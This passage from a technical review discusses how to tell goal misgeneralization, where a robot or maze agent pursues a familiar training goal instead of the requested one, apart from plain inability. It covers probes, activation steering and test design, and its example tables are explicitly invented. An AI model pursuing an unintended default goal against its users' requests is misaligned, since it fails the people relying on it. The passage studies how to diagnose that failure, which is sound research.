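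The gains for π0.5 are good evidence of unused ability, because neither version received a demonstration of the requested tasks and, as Fang and colleagues point out, guidance cannot create a skill that is entirely absent. But weakening the default often did not lead to success on the requested task. With the vision-only model, OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task much less often than before, but the requested one hardly more often. Some of the trials in which it completed neither task may have ended like the movement that stops between the two cups, since the researchers found that too much guidance makes movements less accurate.

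Guidance amplifies the instruction's effect on the action, so it does nothing if there is no effect and makes errors worse if the effect is in the wrong direction. A small gain from guidance therefore does not show that the ability is missing. On LIBERO-CF's spatial tasks, the vision-only version of guidance raised π0.5's success by 7.2 points, whereas removing the training object raised it by 30. For OpenVLA-OFT, the gains were 6.8 and 13.3 points.

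On the real robot arm, guidance helped to distinguish failures to choose the right target from failures to pick it up. When Fang and colleagues asked for the mustard bottle or the can of Pringles, π0.5 went to the right object in all 20 trials with guidance, up from 14 without it, and successes rose from 5 to 10. The ten remaining failures came from handling the object. Guidance helped much less with the row of identical cups. When asked for the left one, the robot still went to the middle cup in seven of ten trials.

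Guidance could also succeed just by pushing the arm away from the familiar object and towards whatever else is nearby. The cup robot's engineers can check for this by repeating the test with a request for a green bowl. If guidance improves success on both requests, with each requested object in its own position in the scene, the instruction is selecting the target.

### Editing the activity of a maze agent

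Some methods change the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between its input and output. In an early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

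Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close.

The researchers found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network followed the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activity in one maze with activity recorded in another. This changed the agent's most likely move at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place in both. The 11% figure is a control for the disturbance caused by swapping activity of any kind.

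They then set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of these channels, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is direct evidence that it could navigate to places it did not usually go. The edit did not work everywhere, and squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the agent must have had other ways of tracking it.

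Two further edits show why a failed attempt at steering means little. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to, even though the agent could reach the cheese and did so in most mazes. A similar edit for the corner worked only when added. It strengthened the agent's default tendency to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency. Testers who had tried only the two unsuccessful edits could have concluded that the agent's behaviour was fixed.

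### Combining the hidden states of two familiar tasks

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tested the robot policy π0 on 20 tasks that recombine parts of familiar ones. For example, π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, and the new task was to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Across the 20 tasks, π0 succeeded in 9% of trials. When Li blended its hidden states from the two familiar tasks behind each new one, it succeeded in 83% without retraining.

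Li first ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of each familiar task and averaged the hidden states at the positions of the instruction's words. The resulting pattern can largely replace the instruction. With a blank instruction, π0 succeeded on 28%, 16% and 23% of trials in LIBERO's Object, Goal and Spatial subsets. Adding the pattern for the right task raised these rates to 94%, 82% and 81%.

For a new task, Li combined two patterns, $T_1$ for the task that supplies the beginning and $T_2$ for the one that supplies the end. If $h$ is the ordinary hidden state, the edited one simplifies to

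$$h' = h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2)$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during the task. At the start, the edit pushes the network towards the first task and away from the second. Halfway through, it has no effect. By the end, it pushes the other way. The robot therefore begins as though it were putting cream cheese in a bowl and finishes as though it were putting something on the cabinet.

The rise from 9% to 83% makes it very unlikely that π0 lacked the necessary movements, but it leaves the three abilities other than execution largely untested. It does not show that π0 could have planned the task, because Li chose the two source tasks, their order and the speed of the switch, and made the switch earlier by hand for a wine bottle that stood close to its destination. It also does not show that π0 could find the objects, because most of the new tasks used familiar positions and Li, too, found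 that VLAs tend to go to an object's old place.

### Steering towards success

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, compared steering directly with retraining. They recorded hidden states from 15 attempts at a task, some successful and some not, and calculated which patterns of activity were common in the successes but not in the failures. While the robot acted, a filter preserved those patterns and weakened the rest:

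$$M = (1 - \beta)I + \beta C$$

$M$ multiplies the hidden state at one layer, $I$ leaves it unchanged, $C$ is the filter, and $\beta$ sets the strength between 0 and 1. This improved success more than fine-tuning on the same 15 attempts did, in 30 new trials per task with configurations not included in those attempts. Average success rose by over 20 percentage points in simulation and over 40 on real robots.

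Miao and colleagues conclude that the policies contain useful knowledge that the part producing the movements does not use. The method improves performance on a task the robot can already do some of the time, and for two of the benchmarks they chose partly trained models that still made mistakes. The method needs recorded successes, so it cannot start from a fully collapsed robot, which has none. The cup robot's engineers could record some successes by removing the red cup, then put it back and apply the filter.

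The engineers could also copy hidden states from one run to another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes several versions of this for VLAs, including one where the scene stays the same but the instructions name different objects. The engineers would record the hidden states from a run in which the robot fetches the blue cup with no red cup present, then insert them step by step into a run with both cups. Copying a whole run's states may only replay a movement, so they should move the blue cup between runs. If the arm goes to the cup's old position, the copied states contained a route rather than a target.

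Poor performance can also confound this kind of test. When Arghal and colleagues copied hidden states between mazes to see whether a language model's next move would change, they used only pairs in which the best moves differed and the model had chosen a best move in both mazes. Poor navigation in either maze therefore could not explain an unchanged move.

### Instructions that the network encodes but does not follow

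In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues also examined the hidden states of policies that had mostly gone for a scene's original target when asked for another object. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are VLAs, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA are the two policies that also learn to predict how a scene will change. In simulation, every requested object had appeared in the training data. These are the results for each policy:

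| Setting and model | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
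| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

When π0.5 went for the requested object in simulation, it completed the task about 88% of the time ($11.5/13.0$), at least as good as its 80% with the original object. This suggests that choosing the object was a much bigger problem than handling it, although the few trials in which it chose correctly may have been unusually easy. On the real robot, the same ratio was only 54%, compared with 92% for the original object.

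The instruction did affect the policies. Replacing the object names with random nouns barely changed π0.5's success on the usual tasks in LIBERO's Object subset, from 98.2% to 96.6%, but a random sentence reduced it to 64.9%. In the Goal subset, where the scene does not indicate the task, the random sentence reduced success from 98.0% to 11.7%.

Jiang and colleagues also used each model's own output stage to convert its intermediate hidden states into provisional movements. For one successful run per model, they measured how much these movements changed when they altered the original instruction. Naming another object in the scene changed the movements more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence changed them most. This comparison doesn't measure whether the movements shifted toward the requested object.

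Next, they used linear probes to look for the requested object in the hidden states of the two VLAs. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. They built 60 simulated cases from ten scenes with six possible targets each, and 36 real ones from six scenes and six targets. They averaged the hidden states over the words of each instruction and tested the probes on held-out cases. The probes identified the requested object with what the paper calls "essentially perfect" accuracy, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on robot tasks. The probes identified the scene almost as well.

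To see how much the instruction contributed to the movements, the researchers added up the information that the action-producing part of each model drew from each kind of input, weighted by attention. These are the shares that came from the instruction:

| Model | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 (a two-armed simulation) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

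The camera images or the robot's record of its own position accounted for more of the attention than the instruction did. In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. The instruction could still control the choice with a small share of the attention, since one word is enough to distinguish two objects. The researchers do not claim that the attention pattern caused the failures.

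Fine-tuning also reorganised π0.5's hidden states for the instructions, which had grouped by requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. The researchers then summarised each layer's activity with 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the target could explain and how much only the scene could. From the second layer onwards, every component shifted towards the scene. The target could still be detected, but it explained less of the variation.

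### From decodable to able

The probes show that the object's name was still present inside the network, but not that the network had linked "milk" to the carton on the table. All the instructions had the form "pick up the [object] and place it in the basket", so only the object's name differed, and a probe that reads the hidden states of those words can succeed by recognising the name. The probes therefore do not establish that the robot had identified the right object when it went for another. Jiang and colleagues express the same reservation, and add that a decodable target may play no part in the policy's decisions.

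Even if a probe finds the carton's position, the part of the network that produces movements may never have learned to use it. The researchers train the probe, but not the policy, on labelled answers. The cup robot's vision layers might distinguish a blue cup from the table, but if nothing later in the network responds to the difference, the robot could not fetch the cup without further training.

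There is also a danger that the probe has learned the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar could help a probe learn these labels, so it had to memorise them word by word. They define

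$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the second probe can memorise almost anything, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also reverse a comparison based on accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0).

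*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, still recommends reading probe accuracy this way. When selectivity is low, testers cannot tell whether the probe found the information or learned the task, so low selectivity does not prove that the information is absent.

Jiang and colleagues report no control task, and the standard one, which would give "milk" one fixed random label and "ketchup" another, would not have helped much. Each target object corresponds to one name, so a probe that can recognise the ten names can learn the random labels as well as the real ones. Selectivity, the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control, would be close to zero however the network works. A more useful probe would predict where the requested object is in the image, which requires both the instruction and the picture,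 and would be tested on scenes held out of its training. Its control task could assign each object name a random position and keep it fixed across scenes.

Researchers have similarly adapted control tasks to rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a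 perfect probe scores 1. For the cup robot, the corresponding control would shuffle the labels within each scene.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's success on random labels comes only from the probe, and not also from the representation it reads. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting a pretrained language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. Other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

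If a probe fails to find information in a model, that doesn't prove the model lacks it. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct a maze from the hidden states of a language model that was moving through it. Of the moves that looked like mistakes on the reconstructed map, 86.6% were optimal in the real maze for 7-by-7 mazes, and 61.1% for 15-by-15 mazes. The model was evidently using information that the probes had missed or decoded incorrectly.

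Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe has found by using the probe's weights to change the network's hidden state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. A linear probe had learned a set of weights for each step of a plan, and adding those weights to the hidden state at a given square made the network represent that step there. In levels with a short and a long route, the agent normally took the short one. When the researchers wrote the long route into its hidden states, the agent followed it, whichever layer they edited.

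The cup robot's engineers could train a probe on familiar red and green cups to read the requested cup's position from the hidden state, then use it to write in the blue cup's position. If the arm goes to the blue cup, and to other positions when those are written in instead, the robot can act on the information when it is present. The original failure must then have come earlier: either the robot did not find the blue cup, or it did not use the request to select it. The engineers should also try adding random patterns of the same size to the hidden state, since any large disturbance might divert the arm from the red cup.

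## Judging mixed and ambiguous results

Different tests of the same agent can give conflicting results. The cup robot might pass every competence probe, improve only a little once the red cup is gone, and then reach for a bowl. Before the first trial, engineers should write down a rule for combining such results.

The table below gives one.

| Competence probe | Familiar object removed | Matched control | Where the agent went | Verdict |
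|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Success rises close to the ceiling | Familiar goal succeeds far more often | To the familiar goal | Collapse |
| Fails | Success stays low | Both goals fail about equally often | To the requested goal, but it did not finish | Inability |
| Passes some parts, weak on others | Success rises but stays well below the ceiling | Familiar goal succeeds more often | Sometimes to the familiar goal, sometimes to the requested one | Both |
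| Fails only on perceiving the new target | Success stays low | Familiar goal succeeds far more often | To the familiar goal | Undecided |
| Passes | Success stays low | Familiar goal succeeds far more often | To a fixed place, or nowhere clear | Undecided |
| Passes | Success rises no more than when an irrelevant object goes | Familiar goal succeeds more often | To several different objects | Undecided |

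Diagnosing collapse requires all four results, because each excludes a different explanation. The probes show that the robot has the separate abilities, and the removal test shows that it can combine them to reach the held-out goal. The matched control makes difficulty an unlikely cause. The record of where the robot went shows that it pursued the red cup rather than freezing.

Where the agent went is often the most useful evidence of inability. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) reports that most VLAs built on pretrained vision-language models had the right intention in 80–100% of trials, but completed the task far less often. Policies that attempt the right task this often cannot often be collapsing to a default goal, so their main problem is execution.

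π0.5 probably belongs in the row for "both". In Fang and colleagues' removal test, its success more than doubled without the training object, but it still failed nearly half the time. Engineers who want to know how much each cause contributes can divide the shortfall numerically.

In the first undecided row, the robot cannot see the blue cup, so nobody knows whether it would ignore the request if it could see the cup. In the second, its default may be a place, a movement, or something the testers have not thought of. In the third, clutter may confuse it, or it may switch between several training goals.

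When two results conflict, a success should count for more than a failure, because a failure has many possible causes, including a badly worded request. Suppose the robot fails the perception probe, but brings the blue cup and other objects on request once the red cup is gone. It must be able to see the blue cup, so the probe was probably faulty.

### When the agent does not recognise the new goal

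A test can appear to measure a preference when the agent cannot see one of the options. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When it later chose a yellow gem over a red line, it seemed to prefer colour to shape. But the agent received an image of the maze that had been shrunk from 512 pixels wide to 64. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that, in a sample of 100 levels, this shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

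They removed this difference by redrawing the objects and using small mazes, and the first agent they trained still preferred the gem. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of them strongly preferred the gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose it, and when it was blue, some agents could no longer find their way to either object efficiently.

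Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the agents receive colour. Images reach them as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line mainly through the red channel would barely detect a green line, so it would go for the gem, while an agent that relied on the green channel could detect it easily.

Such a failure can reasonably be called inability. An agent that cannot detect an object cannot deliberately fetch it, however much weight it gives the request. The failure also has to be fixed like a missing ability, because nothing else can help until engineers improve the agent's vision.

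What the agent does instead can support calling it a goal failure. If the cup robot had learned to fetch what it is asked for but could not see the blue cup, it should act as it would if the cup were missing, perhaps by searching or stopping. Bringing the red cup suggests that it has learned something else. Training may also have produced the poor vision and the wrong goal together. For example, a maze agent that seeks whatever appears in the red channel has learned one rule that determines both what it detects and what it pursues.

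By definition, default-goal collapse requires that the agent be able to reach the requested goal, so the failure counts as inability. Testers should still report how often the agent went to its default, because better vision may not be enough to fix the failure.

Another test could separate perception from selection. Suppose the robot's training included requests such as "fetch the red cup beside the green bowl". The engineers put out two red cups, one beside a blue cup and one beside a yellow cup, and ask for "the red cup beside the blue cup". Both candidates are red, so a preference for red cannot explain which one the robot picks. If the robot picks correctly well over half the time as the engineers vary the positions, it can see the blue cup and connect it with the word. Its failure to fetch the blue cup itself is then a selection problem. If it picks at random, it may not see the cup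 or may not know the word, and the engineers would need to test those abilities separately.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same distinction inside VLAs. They asked whether a robot that misses a moved object has lost the ability to locate it from its name, has the ability but does not use it, or uses it but something else overrides the result. In π0.5, the request can influence the robot's movements by two routes. One passes through the parts of the image that match the object's name, and the other goes directly from the instruction to the action. They blocked routes selectively and found that the image route was already guiding the robot towards the object, but the direct route overrode it.

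Their remedy, PSG, raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. With or without PSG, the robot completed about three quarters of the trials in which it reached the object, so success rose almost entirely because it reached the object more often. The diagnosis may not apply to other models. In several of them, the attention linked to the object's name did not follow the object to its new position, which could mean they had partly lost the ability to locate it.

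An agent can also succeed without seeing its target. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested agents in mazes where both objects were invisible. A random agent took 96 steps on average to reach one, but some trained agents took only 38, perhaps because they had learned an efficient way to search. Testers should therefore include trials in which the target is present but missing from the agent's image, and conclude that the agent sees the target only if it does better when the target is visible.

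### When the new goal may be too hard

An agent may follow unfamiliar requests when they are easy and fall back on a familiar goal when they are hard. The cup robot might fetch a blue cup from the table but bring the red one when the blue cup is on a high shelf. If the robot were tested only with the shelf, this would look like collapse.

Testers could check for fallback by varying the difficulty of the held-out goal while keeping the familiar goal the same. This is a proposal, and the numbers below are invented. The ceiling measures difficulty, and the last two columns show how often each robot brings the red cup when asked for the blue one.

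| Position of the blue cup | Ceiling | Robot that falls back | Collapsed robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the red cup | 95% | 5% | 80% |
| Back of the table | 75% | 30% | 82% |
| High shelf | 40% | 70% | 79% |

A default rate that rises with difficulty suggests fallback, while a flat rate suggests collapse. The range of difficulty has to include some very easy versions, because a robot that finds every version too hard would also have a flat rate.

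A higher shelf may also make the cup harder to see, so testers should vary difficulty in several ways. For example, they could make the blue cup heavier without changing its appearance. The robot cannot detect the extra weight until it tries to lift the cup. A robot that falls back should therefore reach for the blue cup first and then the red one, while a collapsed robot would go straight to the red cup.

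The closest existing evidence comes from Mini and colleagues' study of a maze agent that had to choose between the cheese and its usual corner. The agent was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the path to it was longer and two straight-line distances stayed the same. In all 13 networks they compared, each trained with the cheese in a different-sized area, a longer path was associated with a lower chance of pursuing the cheese.

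That looks like fallback, but two other results complicate this interpretation. Straight-line distance to the cheese also helped predict the agent's choice, even after controlling for path length. Walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to effort, so nearby cheese may attract the agent just by being close in the image. Distance to the corner, on its own, did not help predict the choice, although an agent comparing effort should be more willing to go to the corner when it is near.

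An agent may also give up on a goal it could reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent that wrongly judges a reachable target impossible may turn to a riskier one. One cause of this misjudgment is training that pairs each situation only with targets from the same short episode, so the agent never learns about distant ones.

The thesis adds a component that learns to estimate how many steps a target is from the current state. If $D(s,g)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to target $g$, and $s'$ is the state after one step, the component learns from the rule

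$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

If an agent estimates how many steps it needs to reach a goal, testers can compare that estimate with the true distance. The count is zero once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends without reaching it. If the agent treats a goal 30 steps away as unreachable, its rising default rate comes from poor judgement of distance, which is itself a missing ability.

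Difficulty can also make errors less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran language models at least 30 times on most questions and divided their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias comes from making the same mistake each time, and variance from giving different answers to the same question. The researchers call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence". In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, it was higher on questions that needed longer reasoning. These questions were also harder, but the same pattern appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was similar. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

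An agent may pursue its default goal less often as a task gets harder, because its mistakes become more scattered. This would be evidence that the agent is becoming less able to reach held-out goals, but the default could still be strong on easier versions of the task.

Error-incoherence cannot replace a record of where the agent went. Suppose a robot asked for the blue cup brings it half the time and the red cup the other half. Using the squared-error version of the measure, its squared bias and variance are both 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 50%. A second robot given the same request never brings the blue cup and is equally likely to bring the red cup, a bowl or nothing. Its squared bias is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3, so its error-incoherence is 33%. The first robot has the higher error-incoherence even though it brings the same familiar cup every time it makes a mistake.

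### Agents that mix or switch goals

An average can hide a clear pattern. If the robot brings the red cup in half of all trials, it may be choosing at random, or it may always bring the red cup when the cup is on the left and never when the cup is on the right. At a 2023 workshop on goal-conditioned learning, Dorn and colleagues offered "implicit goal conditioning" as an attempted explanation for the mixtures of goals they had found. Under this explanation, subtle features of the environment act like an extra goal input and determine which goal the agent pursues.

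Testers can look for such features by repeating each scene many times and reporting its results separately. If the robot chooses consistently within scenes but differently between them, testers can change one feature at a time, such as which side the red cup is on. The robot may collapse fully in some types of scene and succeed fully in others, so each type needs its own verdict. If the robot's choice varies even when the scene stays the same, no visible feature can explain that variation.

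Some robots switch goals during a trial. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two VLAs that differed only in their training data. The standard one was trained on recorded tasks with their usual instructions. For the other, a vision-language model suggested different instructions that also fit the recorded scenes, and a simpler robot policy supplied the matching movements. This produced 500,000 extra instructions from about 60,000 recordings of a robot arm.

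The two policies moved objects about equally well without distractors, but the second succeeded twice as often when distractors were present. The researchers report that the standard policy "often oscillates between modes" when it could plausibly do several things, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth.

The standard policy succeeded without distractors, which is evidence that it could handle the objects, so its main trouble was choosing between tasks. But it did not collapse to a single default. Glossop and colleagues ran ten trials on each of six tasks with each policy, which is enough to support the overall difference but not to establish a pattern of switching for each task. Testers who want to study switching should record the arm's target throughout each trial, because a robot that turns back and forth between goals until time runs out reaches neither.

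A change of direction can also have other causes. In the same study, the robot that learned from the extra instructions succeeded in 63% of trials driving through a hallway in the morning, but in only 37% when a person walked in front of it. It often avoided the person and then failed to return to its task, which does not mean that it had switched to another goal.

*APT* (2026) gives an example of how to sort such failures. π0.5 failed in all 20 trials that required a chain of tasks. In 12, it did the wrong subtask or switched between subtasks at the wrong time, and in eight it had trouble identifying the target within the right subtask. A new policy succeeded in 13 trials, chose or timed a subtask wrongly in two, misidentified the target in four and failed to carry out the movement in one. π0.5's failures were therefore mostly not physical, but the counts don't show how often it returned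 to a default, because switching too early and repeating a familiar task are in the same category.

### Looking for the wrong default

Purposeful behaviour can look random to testers who have the wrong default in mind. In the coloured-sphere experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent followed its partner. A tester who expected it to repeat the order of spheres from an earlier episode might have thought it was confused. When its partner visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. A score well below random suggests that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent without any aim should get some choices right by accident. The agent in the experiment also received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect its mistake but did not use it.

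An agent's training does not reliably predict its default goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained an agent to reach a red line, and it chose a blue line over a green one. One of 512 agents trained to reach a white line did worse than random when the lines appeared in only one colour channel, but was strongly attracted to purple lines. Brown and Young found that training on one colour or shape could make agents more or less attracted to another. When two training goals shared a feature, reversing their order could also change the agents' final preferences.

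Brown and Young dealt with this by testing pairs drawn from 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. The cup robot's engineers could do the same with cups, bowls and other objects, recording which one the robot reaches first. They should also test whether the default is a movement, as was done with the permeable wall for the CoinRun agent. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot made almost the same movement as before and picked up the familiar bottle of salad dressing.

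An agent may also avoid the object it doesn't prefer. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time. An agent that strongly prefers one object and is indifferent to the other should therefore reach its preferred object first in about 80% of trials. Some agents trained on a red line reached it before a blue or green line more often than that. These agents seemed to be avoiding the other lines, which the researchers suggest they may have perceived as walls.

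A wide search will turn up some false defaults. If an agent had no preferences at all, testing 276 pairs at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 14 apparent preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent that seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. But each preference was between 45% and 50%, and they concluded that the cycle was almost certainly a statistical accident. Testers should use one set of trials to find a likely default and a fresh set to confirm it.

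### Whether the distinction survives in practice

Some researchers doubt that testers can reliably tell the two kinds of failure apart. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, writes that goal misgeneralization is often hard to distinguish from capability misgeneralization, and that in real settings the wrong goal may itself cause a capability failure. Her example is a system that learned to classify skin tumours as malignant when a ruler appeared in the photograph. Because it relies on the ruler, it predicts malignancy poorly on more varied images. Hadshar adds that existing examples show how systems behave, but not whether they have learned a goal.

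The two failures can have a common cause, but they are still different. Testers could give the classifier photographs without rulers. If it identifies malignant tumours accurately, it had learned the medical signs and the ruler was overriding them. If it does no better than chance, it probably never learned those signs, because the ruler was enough to get the right answer in training. In that case, a wrong goal led to inability. The distinction is about what the system can do now, regardless of how it got there, and engineers need to know this to decide whether to weaken the link with rulers or teach the medical signs.

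Hadshar also mentions a possible answer to the doubt about inner goals, which is that if a sufficiently capable system acts as though it has the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice, whatever it represents internally. This supports defining a default goal by behaviour, but it does not address the concern about capability, since a system that fails through incompetence may also behave badly.

Part of the objection remains, because testers cannot always remove a default, and an agent that misjudges which goals it can reach has a problem with both ability and choice. A table of verdicts should therefore allow for "both" and "undecided". Hadshar suggests that systems whose wrong goals also make them incompetent are unlikely to be released to the public. This is less reassuring for an agent that takes requests, because it may do well on familiar goals and fail only after release, when someone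 asks for a new one.

### What to publish with the verdict

Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered the disappearing lines while trying to reproduce the original maze result with its published code. Other researchers can check a verdict in this way only if the testers give enough detail. For the cup robot, with invented numbers, this would include:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The ability in question | Fetching a blue cup within 60 seconds, without further training |
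| The threshold for a default | Brings the red cup in at least 80% of blue-cup trials |
| What training contained | Blue cups in 300 scenes, never as the goal, and the word "blue" only in "push the blue cup" |
| Every outcome, as a count | Blue cup 12, red cup 164, bowl 6, nothing 18 |
| First target and any switch | Headed for the blue cup in 20 trials, then turned to the red one in five |
| Repeats and number of agents | Ten trials at each of 20 positions, for each of five robots trained with different seeds |
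| Controls and ceiling | Results with a bowl removed, and for a second robot trained on blue cups |
| Defaults considered | Six candidates, with the red cup confirmed in fresh trials |
| What would have changed the verdict | Success below 30% without the red cup would have ruled out a verdict of collapse |

Testers should publish the results for each scene and each robot separately, because an average can combine a robot that always collapses with one that never does. They should also publish the exact wording of the requests, recordings of the trials, and the code that prepares the agent's input. The recordings should include the images at the resolution the agent received, because in the original maze experiment, a person looking at the full-size images could see the red line even in the mazes where it was invisible to the agent.
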